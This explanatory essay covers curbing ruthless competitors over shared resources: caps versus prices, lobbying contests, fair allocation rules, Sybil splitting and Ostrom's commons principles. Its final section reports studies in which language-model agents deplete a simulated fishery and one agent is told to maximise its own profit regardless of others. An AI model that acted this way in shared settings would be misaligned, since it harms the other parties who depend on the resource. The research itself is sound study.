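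Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that eudaemonic life would survive if the people who value it paid for it themselves, as they pay for holidays now. The more productive agents might rob the others, openly or by getting laws passed in their own favour. The eudaemonic agents might change over the generations, with more of them abandoning their values than returning to them. And the survival of eudaemonic life benefits everyone who cares about it, whether or not they contributed. If a million people care about it but no single contribution makes a visible difference, each has a reason to keep the money, and eudaemonic life may die out even though they all wanted it to survive.

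A tax also works only inside the territory of whoever collects it. If one country's tax holds its firms to 4 per cent growth while its neighbour's firms grow at 5 per cent, selection continues between the countries. Bostrom adds that governments may foresee this and drop the tax long before they fall behind. He concludes that such a policy could last only under what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers or a self-enforcing moral code. His conclusion depends on the tax slowing growth. A country whose minimum standards made its firms more productive, say because rested crews lose fewer boats, would not have this problem.

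### A limit or a price

A cap fixes the amount of something and leaves the cost uncertain, whereas a tax fixes the price and leaves the amount uncertain. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the merits of the two in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). An authority that knew all the costs and benefits could get the same result with either, so the choice matters only when the authority is unsure of them.

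Suppose the authority wants a catch of 300 tonnes. It charges a fee of 10 per tonne and expects the crews to stop at 300, but fishing is cheaper than it thought and they land 340. If the stock collapses when the catch passes 310, the fee has ruined the fishery, whereas a cap of 300 would have cost only some profit. If instead every tonne does exactly 10 of damage however many the boats land, 340 is the better catch, because each of the extra 40 tonnes earned at least as much as the damage it did. A cap of 300 would have prevented that gain.

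Weitzman derived a formula for the difference. Suppose each further unit of restraint costs c more than the one before and brings b less benefit. Let σ² be the variance of the authority's error about the cost of a unit. The price then beats the quantity, on average, by

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

so a quantity limit is better whenever b is larger than c. If σ² is 4, b is 3 and c is 1, the price does worse by 4. If b is 1 and c is 3, it does better by only 0.44. And if b is 3 and c is 0.1, the price does worse by 580, because when costs barely rise, a small mistake in the fee causes a huge change in behaviour. Weitzman inferred that prices can go disastrously wrong in more situations than quantities can, which makes a cap the more cautious choice.

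His examples of cases that call for a quantity all have thresholds. If a rescue needs a certain number of flights, offering a price per flight could bring too few planes, which would be a disaster, or more than anyone can use. Another example is the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. The opposite case is an industry with many independent producers. A single price gets those with low costs to do more of the work, and their individual surprises partly cancel out. (He was comparing the price with a fixed amount for each producer. Tradable quotas can also shift work to whoever does it most cheaply.)

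Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), in *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, applied the formula to fishing. They concluded that taxes are likely to beat tradable quotas for schooling fish that take no searching to find, where the cost curve is steeper than the benefit curve. The analysis may fail where the cost of a catch depends on how many fish are left. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, later found for pollution that each of several governments can use the same rule to choose its best instrument, as long as their uncertainties are independent. But each government applies the rule to its own benefits, so it can pick the right instrument and still set it too low for its neighbours.

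The formula adds up everyone's costs and benefits but doesn't show who wins. Under a fee of 10 per tonne, a crew that goes without sleep pays the same rate as one that rests. An authority worried about ruthless competitors has to decide which effects to count before it chooses between a limit and a price.

### When a cap raises spending

In the contest between the boat owners, the 10-unit cap reduced total spending from 40 to 30. In 1998, the economists Che and Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* that a cap can raise total spending when the highest spender takes everything. Suppose two lobbyists want the same government contract, which is worth 100 to one and 50 to the other. The politician gives it to whichever spends more, and neither gets any money back.

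Without a cap, the weaker lobbyist would never spend more than 50, and the stronger can always spend slightly more. Both keep their spending unpredictable, because a rival who knew the amount could outspend it. The weaker lobbyist spends nothing half the time and averages 12.5, while the stronger averages 25. Together they spend 37.5 on average, and the stronger wins three times out of four.

Now the government limits each of them to 24, so the stronger lobbyist can no longer outspend the weaker one. Spending 24 gives the weaker lobbyist an even chance at a prize worth 50. That chance is worth 25, so the weaker lobbyist spends the limit every time, and so does the stronger one. Total spending rises to 48, and each wins half the time.

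With these values, a limit raises average spending only if it is between 18.75 and 25. A lower limit reduces spending, and one between 25 and 50 changes neither average spending nor each lobbyist's odds of winning. Che and Gale count the change in the odds as a loss, because the contract goes more often to the lobbyist who values it less. They acknowledge that this could be a gain if the stronger side is a company and the weaker one represents consumers, many of whom leave the lobbying to others. A cap can likewise be worth having if it takes the resource away from a ruthless party, even when it increases waste.

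Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, found that the effect disappears in lottery contests, where spending more improves the odds without guaranteeing a win. The boat owners' contest follows the lottery formula. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that even when the highest spender always wins, a lower cap always reduces expected total spending, though it may raise actual spending in a particular case.

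A laboratory test did not produce the increase either. In *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022) had 240 people, mainly students, bid against each other in pairs under five sets of rules. The prize was worth 180 units of play money to the stronger player and 60 to the weaker. In theory, a cap of 29 should have raised their combined bids from 40 to 58. Combined bids averaged 45.7 without an effective cap and 45.4 with the cap. The weaker players bid more under the cap, 20.2 instead of 12.4, but the stronger players bid less, 25.2 instead of 33.3. About a fifth of the weaker players' bids under the cap were zero, although in theory they should always have bid 29. Each set of rules had only six independent groups of players, so a small rise could have gone undetected, but the predicted rise of nearly half probably would not have.

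A cap on each participant can also raise the total by attracting more participants. In the model in *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation*, a moderate cap improves each lobby's bargaining position because a politician can no longer ask for more than the limit. This makes lobbying more profitable, so more groups do it, and total contributions may rise even though each one is smaller. The paper reports evidence from US states that is consistent with this. A limit on each boat's hours would have the same weakness if anyone could launch another boat.

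### Substitution

So far the competitors have had only one way to compete. When they have others, they can shift their effort from what a rule counts to what it does not, which is called substitution. In the boat owners' contest, suppose the cap of 10 units applies only to hours at sea, and the owners can also catch more by fitting bigger engines. A unit of effort from engine power costs 50 per cent more than one from hours at sea, or 1.5 for the ruthless owner and 3 for the careful one. The careful owner stops at 10 units, because a bigger engine would cost more than it brought in. The ruthless owner buys enough engine power to add 4.5 units. His share of the catch, which the cap had cut from 67 to 50 per cent, rises to 59 per cent.

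The hours reported under the rule would show none of this, since both boats would report exactly the permitted number. Governments that limited warships and missiles had the same problem. Kaplan and Wettstein's *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a comment on an earlier paper of the same name, describes how the University of Oregon followed strict rules on recruiting football players but spent $3 million on a locker room.

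Kaplan and Wettstein then reworked the lobbying contest for caps that a competitor can get around at extra cost. Suppose the same two lobbyists face a limit of 10 on money but can also offer favours, which sway the politician half as much as money for the same cost. Their average combined spending on money falls from 37.5 to 13.5, but they spend the other 24 on favours, so their total cost is unchanged. The stronger lobbyist still wins three times out of four, because both know that it can again outspend the weaker one, though by a less efficient route.

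This result holds only if getting around the cap costs both sides the same. In their reply, Che and Gale considered a stronger side that is better at raising money and so relies on it more. A limit on money can then constrain only the stronger side, which makes the contest closer, lets the weaker side win more often and raises total costs, much as in the original paper. The effect also depends on the penalty for breaking the cap. When one side can compete at lower cost than the other, fines proportional to the excess leave total costs unchanged, because the side that would have won still wins at the same expense. A penalty such as prison adds the same burden to both sides, which narrows the gap between them and raises total costs.

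When a cap limits one way of competing, competitors may switch to another, and whether that does harm depends on what they switch to. Kaplan and Wettstein point out that the public may prefer that colleges attract athletes with new gyms rather than cash. A fishing crew that has used up its permitted hours might buy better sonar, or stop servicing the life raft to save time in port.

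## Can a resource be divided so that demanding more gains nothing?

The boat owners and lobbyists won their shares by spending effort or money. When an operator hands out the resource, people compete by asking for it, and the value a ruthless agent gives up is honesty. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan share a computer that is available for 10 hours a day. They need 2, 2.6, 4 and 5 hours, a total of 13.6, so at least one of them must get less than they need.

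The operator could divide the time in proportion to what each person asks for. If all four are honest, Dan gets about 3.7 hours. If he claims 50 hours instead of 5, he gets about 8.5, and Ada's share falls from an hour and a half to 20 minutes.

Under a rule called max-min fairness, Dan gains nothing from this lie. The operator first offers everyone an equal 2.5 hours. Ada needs only 2, which leaves 8 hours for the other three, or 2.67 each. Ben needs only 2.6, which leaves 5.4 hours for Cleo and Dan, or 2.7 each. Both want more than that, so the division ends there. If Dan claims 50 hours, he still gets 2.7, because his claim matters at each step only if it changes whether he wants more than the current offer.

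A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can do better by misstating their needs. Max-min fairness has this property because everyone whose request isn't fully met gets the same amount, however much they asked for. Cleo and Dan can't raise that amount by asking for more, and they would lose time by asking for less than 2.7 hours. Ada and Ben already have all they need.

But Ben would gain from a lie if he could sell spare time. By claiming 3 hours he would get 2.67, four minutes more than he needs. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies claimants who can always use more, such as the creditors of a bankrupt firm. It cites a 2012 proof that if such claimants can ask for any amount up to a generous common limit without penalty, they end up with equal shares under all the usual rules. The choice of rule therefore matters most when some people lie and others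 don't. If Dan is the only liar, Ada would lose most of her time under proportional division and none under max-min fairness.

### Selfish senders on a network

Computers on a network send data in packets, which switches forward along shared lines. If a switch forwards packets in order of arrival, whoever sends the most gets the largest share of the line's capacity. In 1985 the engineer John Nagle proposed fair queueing, in which the switch keeps a separate queue for each sender and serves the queues in turn. A sender that floods the switch then mainly lengthens its own queue.

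In *Making Greed Work in Networks* (1995), the computer scientist Scott Shenker worked out what happens when every user is selfish. Suppose one user sends at 20 per cent of the line's capacity and another at 60. In Shenker's model, an average of 4 packets are waiting at the switch. Under first come, first served, 1 of them belongs to the lighter user and 3 to the heavier one. If the heavier user goes up to 70 per cent, the total rises to 9 and the lighter user has 2 packets waiting, so its delay doubles even though it is still sending at 20 per cent.

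Shenker compared this with Fair Share, an idealised rule related to fair queueing. The switch gives priority to all of the lighter user's packets and to an equal number of the heavier user's. The lighter user has an average of a third of a packet waiting both before and after the increase, and the heavier user bears all of the added delay.

This changes how much people choose to send. Suppose ten identical users each gain 25 points for a full line's worth of traffic and lose 1 point for each of their packets that is waiting. Under first come, first served, they keep adding traffic until the line is 92 per cent full, and each ends up with 1.2 points. Under Fair Share, they stop at 80 per cent, and each gets 1.6. Users send too much under first come, first served because part of the delay each one causes falls on the others. Fair Share removes that incentive, so they send less without needing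 an agreement.

Fair Share works this well only because the ten users are identical. Shenker proved that when users can differ in how much they mind delay, no rule in the broad class he studied guarantees full efficiency, an outcome where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. But Fair Share is the only rule in that class that always leads selfish users to a single stable outcome, and the only one that guarantees that a user who chooses its own rate sensibly will never prefer another user's combination of speed and delay.

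### Several resources at once

Computing jobs need both processors and memory, in proportions that vary from job to job. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended max-min fairness to this case. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ada's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of Ben's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. One of Ada's tasks takes a ninth of the processors but two-ninths of the memory, so memory is her dominant resource, the one she needs the largest fraction of. Ben's dominant resource is processors.

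The rule raises both users' shares of their dominant resources together until something runs out. Ada runs three tasks, which take 12 of the 18 gigabytes, and Ben runs two, which take 6 of the 9 processors. Each has two-thirds of the supply of their dominant resource. Four gigabytes stay idle because no processor is free to run another task.

Ben can't run more tasks by misstating what they need. If the lie lowers the common share or leaves it at two-thirds, he gets no more processors than before. If it raises the common share, Ada gets more of everything, including processors, and because those had already run out, fewer are left for Ben. This argument assumes that each user needs the resources in fixed proportions.

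Economists would more often give each user an equal share of everything and let them trade at market prices. In this example, Ben would then get 55 per cent of the processors if he is honest, and 60 per cent if he pretends that each task needs 2 gigabytes.

*Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives two examples of users getting around allocation rules on real clusters. One cloud provider set separate quotas for "map" and "reduce" work, the two stages of a common type of data-processing job. Users noticed that the map quota was low and ran their map work in the slots meant for reduce work. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for instance 80 per cent of the time, so some users wrote loops just to keep the processors running. Both are cases of substitution, and the second also wasted the resource the company was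 rationing.

Dominant resource fairness treats the cluster as one big machine, so it can allocate more than the real machines can provide. Wang, Li and Liang (2014), in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*, split the same cluster into one server with 1 processor and 14 gigabytes and another with 8 processors and 4 gigabytes. Ada can now run only two tasks, one on each server, because the first runs out of processors and the second out of memory. Their version of the rule equalises users' dominant shares across the whole pool without exceeding any server's capacity.

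### Sharing chips for AI

*Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) reports that computing clusters have widely adopted the 2011 rule. For clusters of AI chips, operators commonly use a simpler method, dividing them into "virtual clusters" with fixed quotas, according to *DeepShare* (2026). A fixed quota is predictable, and no team can enlarge it by exaggerating its needs, but one team's idle chips are hard for another team to use.

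Max-min fairness would put the idle chips to work, but it doesn't account for past use. A team that needs little in quiet periods and a lot when everyone is busy gets no credit for what it left to others. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three users with the same average need share 6 units in each of five periods. When the operator applies max-min fairness separately in each period, one user gets 10 units in total and another gets 5. Such swings in demand are common. In records from Google and the database company Snowflake, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average for 40 to 70 per cent of users.

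The proposed remedy is a system of credits. Users earn a credit when somebody borrows a unit they left idle, and spend one for each unit they borrow. In tests on real workloads, this narrowed the gap in performance between users by a factor of up to 2.4 without leaving more of the resource idle. Overstating demand never increases a user's total. Understating demand can increase it slightly, but only a user who knows everyone's future demands can be sure of gaining, and a wrong guess can greatly reduce it.

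Strategy-proof rules can also reduce the amount of work done. Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, compared such rules with the most productive fair division. With two types of resource, such as processors and memory, they found a strategy-proof rule whose shortfall becomes negligible as the number of users grows. With three or more types, no such rule exists. With four, any strategy-proof rule that gives every user at least the benefit of an equal split will in the worst cases achieve only about a quarter of what the best fair division would. An ordinary mix of jobs may lose far less.

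### Who controls access, and who needs more

All these rules depend on an operator who can refuse access. Shenker assumed central control of the switches, and a cluster's scheduler controls which task runs next. Nobody has such control over the high seas, or over the chips that different countries buy, which is one reason national limits on computing power are a harder problem.

Equal treatment also ignores differences in need. If Dan needed all 5 hours to finish a calculation that is worthless unless it finishes, his 2.7 hours would be wasted, while Cleo would still be 1.3 hours short. Operators can give some users more weight. If Dan counts double, he gets 4 hours and the others get 2 each. But then somebody has to decide whose work matters more, and users can gain by exaggerating the importance of their work, even though asking for more hours still gains them nothing.

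### One party posing as several

Dan can double his weight without anyone's approval by opening a second account. If he claims 2.5 hours under his own name and 2.5 under a false one, the operator sees five people and offers each of them 2 hours, so Dan gets 4. With three accounts he gets all 5 hours he wanted, while Ada, Ben and Cleo get 1.67 each. Computer scientists call this kind of splitting a Sybil attack. Fishing firms can do something similar by holding quota under several names. Shenker considered it cheating even to open several connections at once on a network that relies on cooperation, and he expected the practice to be widespread.

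Splitting a claim gains nothing under proportional division, since two claims of 2.5 earn as much as one claim of 5. Under another old rule, equal losses, splitting leaves a person with less. The rule takes the same number of hours off every claim, so a person with two accounts loses that amount twice. The table shows how many of the 10 hours Dan gets under each rule.

| Rule | Dan claims 5 hours | Dan claims 50 hours | Dan claims 2.5 hours under each of two names |
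|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Proportional division | 3.7 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Equal losses | 4.1 | 10.0 | 3.6 |

Under max-min fairness, people gain nothing by exaggerating their claims but can gain by splitting them, and the reverse is true of the other two rules. As Zumer and colleagues recount, Barry O'Neill proved in 1982 that, given a few mild conditions, proportional division is the only rule that never lets people gain by splitting or merging claims. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, found the same within a wide family of rules that runs from max-min fairness to equal losses.

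An operator who prefers a rule that resists splitting therefore has to deter exaggeration in some other way, such as by demanding evidence and fining liars. But evidence costs honest people money too. Zumer and colleagues showed that people tell the truth under proportional division only if proving an honest claim is free and each falsely claimed unit costs at least as much as the unit is worth. They found another rule with looser conditions. With four claimants, it guarantees each a quarter of their claim when there is enough, and divides the rest to even out their losses. When there isn't enough, it applies max-min fairness to a quarter of each claim. Under this rule people tell the truth as long as honest proof costs at most a quarter of the amount claimed and lying costs at least three-quarters. (For two claimants it is a rule from the Talmud for a disputed garment, under which they split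 equally only the part that both claim.) They cite an earlier result that claimants also gain nothing by splitting under this rule, provided there is enough to cover more than a quarter of all claims.

The most direct remedy is to give shares to owners instead of accounts. Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, considers AI agents that compete for a limited number of permitted actions. If each agent gets an equal share, an owner who runs 17 of 20 agents gets 85 per cent of the actions. If the actions are instead divided equally among four owners, running extra agents gains an owner nothing. But the operator must then know who owns each agent, and a dishonest owner will try to hide that.

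Charging a price doesn't solve the problem when ownership is hidden. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, asked how a seller could allocate a good so that nobody gains by lying about its value to them or by adding a false bidder. They proved that if the seller treats all bidders alike and never holds anything back, only a second-price auction meets both conditions. A lottery, for example, would reward anyone who entered twice. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the whole resource and pays the second-highest bid.

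The proof doesn't cover every case. A seller who is willing to waste part of the good can make splitting unprofitable. In one example, each additional bidder halves the total amount on offer, so three bidders share only an eighth of the good. If the seller only needs splitting to be unprofitable on average, when all the other bidders are honest, a lottery among everyone who bids above a threshold can work. The result also doesn't extend to sales of many identical units, such as concert tickets, in which each bidder wants only one.

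Operators can also make false identities expensive by requiring a deposit, a phone number or computing work for each account. *Identity Amortization* (2026) describes these requirements as the main economic defence against splitting, but warns that one payment may cover many identities. If a phone number costs $10 and can verify 20 accounts, each account costs 50 cents.

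## Can the users of a shared resource hold back the ruthless themselves?

Fair-division rules need an operator who can turn people away. On many pastures, forests and irrigation canals, the users do this themselves. Hardin's 1968 essay barely considered that possibility. His remedy for an open pasture was "either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise", meaning that either a government would run it or private owners would divide it. Ostrom and others write in *Revisiting the Commons* that many scholars and policymakers used this choice to justify central control of all shared resources, and saw users as trapped until an outside authority freed them.

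Elinor Ostrom argued against this choice in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. She drew on case studies from around the world of farmers, herders and fishers who had made and enforced their own rules, in some places for centuries. The rules differed too much for her to recommend any particular set, but the groups that lasted had more general features in common, which she summed up in eight design principles.

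Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, writes that some groups of users never organise, that others fail, and that few govern a resource without any government rules. But users who do organise can outperform officials. She cites Wai Fung Lam's comparison of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, which found that the farmers' own systems were in better condition, supplied more water and grew more food than the government's, after allowing for differences such as size and terrain. The farmers tended to build with mud, trees and stones, while many government systems had modern engineering.

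### What each principle does to a ruthless user

Suppose the four crews want to govern the fishing ground themselves, and one of them would fish all night if it could. Ostrom's first principle is that everybody knows where the ground ends and who may fish there, so the crews can recognise a fifth boat and send it away. The second is that the rules suit local conditions and people take in proportion to what they contribute, so a crew can't land half the fish and leave the others to mend the jetty.

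The third principle lets most of the people who live under a rule take part in changing it. This restrains the ruthless crew indirectly. Ostrom observed that users who find a system too burdensome, and can't get it changed, may start to cheat whenever they can, and that others then copy them. If most crews accept the rules, fewer of them will cheat, and a ruthless crew will find it harder to hide its own cheating.

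Under the fourth principle, the people who monitor fishing are also users or answer to them, so they have a reason to report a boat that stays out. The fifth principle is that penalties start small and grow with each offence. If a night's illegal fishing brings in 10 tonnes and the other crews notice half the time, a first fine of 5 tonnes leaves it profitable. By the fourth offence the fine may be 40 tonnes, an average loss of 20 tonnes a night when half the nights go unnoticed. Fines that grow this way take little from a crew that stayed out once because its engine failed, but soon make repeated illegal fishing unprofitable.

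A ruthless crew may challenge the rules instead of breaking them. The sixth principle is that users have a quick, cheap and local way to settle disputes, because a crew that wants more fish can usually find a reading of the rules that allows it. The seventh is that governments respect the users' right to make rules. Otherwise, a crew that loses a vote can ask a court or a higher official to overturn the result. The eighth is that small groups belong to larger organisations, which can step in when crews from one harbour obey their own rules but empty the fishing ground next door.

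In Ostrom's account, users change their rules when enough of them expect to gain more than they lose by the change. They lose time reaching agreement, catch while they adjust, and continuing effort on enforcement. How many users are enough depends on how the group makes decisions. In the earlier case, three crews would each gain 20 tonnes from an end to night fishing and the fourth would lose 60. The fourth can block a ban if everyone has to agree, but if a majority is enough, the three will pass it as long as setting it up and enforcing it takes less than the equivalent of 20 tonnes from each of them.

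A vote can therefore restrain a party that would reject any agreement the others could realistically offer. But three ruthless crews could outvote a careful one just as easily. Ostrom warned that a winning coalition may write rules that benefit its own members and harm the rest, and that richer and more powerful users are more likely to belong to it.

### Taking turns with the water

The acequias of northern New Mexico are long-established communities of farmers who share irrigation canals. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, describe how those in the Taos Valley divide their water. In a good year, farmers receive water and owe maintenance work in proportion to the land they own. When water is scarce, the community changes the rule so that every member has enough to survive, and a large landowner can't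 insist on a full share while smaller farms dry out.

The farmers water one section of land at a time, so neighbours waiting their turn can see anyone who takes too long. In Ostrom and Franz Weissing's mathematical models of water theft, users keep theft in check only if whoever catches a thief gains enough to make looking worthwhile. Farmers waiting at the canal are already there to watch, and they get water sooner if they catch someone taking too long.

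The farmers police one another within each community, but they have relied on the state to settle disputes with the community upstream. Disputes between communities have gone to outside courts under several national governments, and some agreements from probate courts more than a century ago are still the basis for sharing water.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Field cases rarely show which part of such a system does the work. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, had people play a game in which they could talk, fine one another, or do both. Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens a round. A token that a player kept out of the shared resource earned 5 points. If the group put in X tokens altogether, the resource paid out 23X − X²/4 points, which the players shared in proportion to their tokens. Compared with keeping every token out, the group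 therefore gained

18X − X²/4

This gain is largest, at 324 points, when the group puts in 36 tokens. But some of the harm from each extra token falls on other players, so purely selfish players put in 8 tokens each, or 64 in all. The group then gains only 128 points.

An agreement to stop at 36 is tempting to break. Suppose one player's part is 4 tokens, which gains that player 36 points. If the others keep their word, a cheat with 10 tokens can put them all in and gain 75. A cheat with 25 tokens can put in 20 and gain 100, while the others' gain per token falls from 9 points to 5. Ostrom later reported these average results for players with 25 tokens:

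| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then use fines that the experimenters had imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who could not talk to one another imposed fines so often that the cost exceeded the benefit. They mostly fined the heaviest users, but some seem to have fined people they suspected of fining them. Groups that talked and then voted for fines did best, and their members broke agreements only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent after a single talk without fines. Part of this advantage may come from differences between groups that vote for fines and those that don't.

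Talk did more than help players work out the best total. When an experimenter, Moir, told players what it was, they changed their behaviour for only one round. In conversation, players also made promises and scolded those who broke them, without knowing who they were. Agreement was possible even when wealth was unequal. In a similar game, Hackett, Schlager and Walker gave some players three times as many tokens as others, and groups that could talk still came close to the best result. All these games, though, tested whether people can end a race when everyone stands to gain from an agreement, and none included a player who preferred the race to continue.

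A weakly enforced rule from outside can protect a shared resource less well than letting its users talk to each other. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) ran a similar game about harvesting from a forest in ten Colombian villages. In five villages, the players could talk. In the other five, the experimenters announced a limit set at the level that was best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding it. Players under the official limit harvested more than those who could talk.

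Later experiments confirm the value of talk but cast doubt on fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports that peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor yield, with or without talk, and that talk was significantly more effective. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) also reports that talk worked better than penalties, in a game where players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. These results are hard to reconcile with the 1992 experiments, where adding fines to a single discussion improved results.

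Punishment has worked better in games where players pay into a common fund instead of taking from a resource. In the version that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000, four players each held 20 tokens, and every token in the fund paid 0.4 to each of them. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 but brought the group 1.6. Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero. When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, they punished those who gave little, and contributions rose, even when the groups changed every round.

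Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game in sixteen cities and reported in 2008 that, in some of them, players often punished people who had contributed more than they had, and punishment did less to raise contributions. If low contributors can also fine high contributors, the right to fine favours neither side, which is one reason for a group to agree first on what deserves a fine.

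### The principles in later cases

Cox and colleagues compared Ostrom's principles with 91 later studies and coded 77 individual cases. They split three of the principles into two parts each. Each count in the table covers only the cases whose descriptions were clear about both the outcome and the principle.

| Principle | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
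| Clear borders around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties that grow | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap local settlement of disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
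| Government respects the users' rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Small groups within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

More than a third of the failures had monitors, but only one of nine had monitors who answered to the users. In the Jylachitti forest in Nepal, households paid two guards and supervised them. In Dhulikhel, another Nepalese forest, local authorities paid the guards and the users did not supervise them. People there were starting to cut too much timber by the end of the study.

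These counts show that the principles and success go together, but how well a group is doing may sometimes explain whether it follows a principle. Agrawal and Chhatre found that Indian forests in poor condition were more likely to have guards, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is in trouble. Some critics object that the principles are too rigid. Herding groups in the Sahel, for example, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they need it.

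The cases counted as successes if the resource was well managed over the long term, no matter who got the most from it. This is a more serious problem for anyone worried about ruthless users. Other critics warn that powerful people can take over a village assembly without changing its outward form. A pasture they controlled might stay green for decades and count as a success.

### Roving bandits

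Growing fines and a bad reputation restrain only those who expect to come back. *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) describes exploitation that depletes a stock faster than regulators can respond. "Roving bandits", a term from the economist Mancur Olson, are fleets or traders that strip one place and move on to the next. Because they do not depend on any one stock, they have no reason to want local rules to work.

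Maine's sea urchins became popular in Japanese sushi markets in the mid-1980s. Catches peaked in 1993 and then fell steeply, according to *Fisheries being plundered, researchers say* (Eilperin, 2006). In the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of "Roving Bandits" to Local Fisheries*, Robert Steneck, a scientist who worked with Berkes, says that almost all of the state's 1,500 urchin harvesters had gone out of business. The harvesters were from Maine, so the roving bandit was largely the trade, which was depleting one urchin stock after another around the world. Maine set up a system in which harvesters shared in management, but it failed to save the fishery.

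Berkes and colleagues warn that a small local stock may vanish before anyone notices a problem, so the rules have to be in place before the danger arrives. Bandits also discourage local conservation, according to SESMAD, a database of environmental case studies. Suppose a tonne of urchins left in the sea becomes 1.3 tonnes by next year. Waiting makes sense if the same people will harvest it. But if there is a 50% chance that strangers will take it first, those who wait can expect only 0.65 tonnes on average, and a careful harvester does better to take the tonne now.

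*Linkages and multilevel systems for matching governance and ecology* (2010) recommends rights to fish particular territories, monitoring that uses fishers' own knowledge, and institutions at every level from local to global. A village can help with the first two, but it can't follow a fleet or a buyer across an ocean.

### Language models at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake, a pasture or a river. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit, so the five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. Most models of that time emptied the resource within two months. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the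 full twelve months in 8 of 15 runs.

Talking reduced the agents' overuse by 21 per cent. They also did better with a prompt that, as worded in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), states the largest sustainable catch and warns that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more. Moir's human players had barely responded to being told the best total. The agents' improvement suggests that they had failed partly because they didn't foresee the consequences, as Piatti and colleagues also concluded.

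The same researchers tested what one ruthless agent does to a group. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to develop restraint before a newcomer joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no concern for the others. The resource lasted the full year in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 without the newcomer, and the average catch per agent over the whole run fell from 66 units to 35. The catches also became much less equal. In one run, the newcomer took a lot at first but cut back after the others talked to it. Fifteen runs are too few to be sure of the drop in survival, though the fall in the catch is large. The original agents could only argue with the newcomer, since the simulation gave them no power to fine or expel it.

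The power to fine may not have helped them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) imitates a human experiment with a common fund and punishment. Punishment raised the human players' final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the models, it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Agents that contributed more were punished more, as in some of the cities that Herrmann and his colleagues studied. Revenge does not seem to explain this, because agents that were punished more in one round did not punish others more in the next.

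In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents more of the powers that Ostrom's users have. Five agents sharing a fishery could propose laws, written as short computer programs, and vote on them. Laws that passed could limit catches, impose fines, redistribute fish or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, and an agent that ran out of savings had to leave the game.

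Rehm tested eight models, with five runs of each. When fish were plentiful, groups completed all twelve rounds with nobody starving in 21 of 40 runs without lawmaking and 30 of 40 with it. The difference is encouraging, but after correction for the number of comparisons, chance could produce one this large about one time in five (p = 0.21). When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, groups did so in only one run with lawmaking and none without it.

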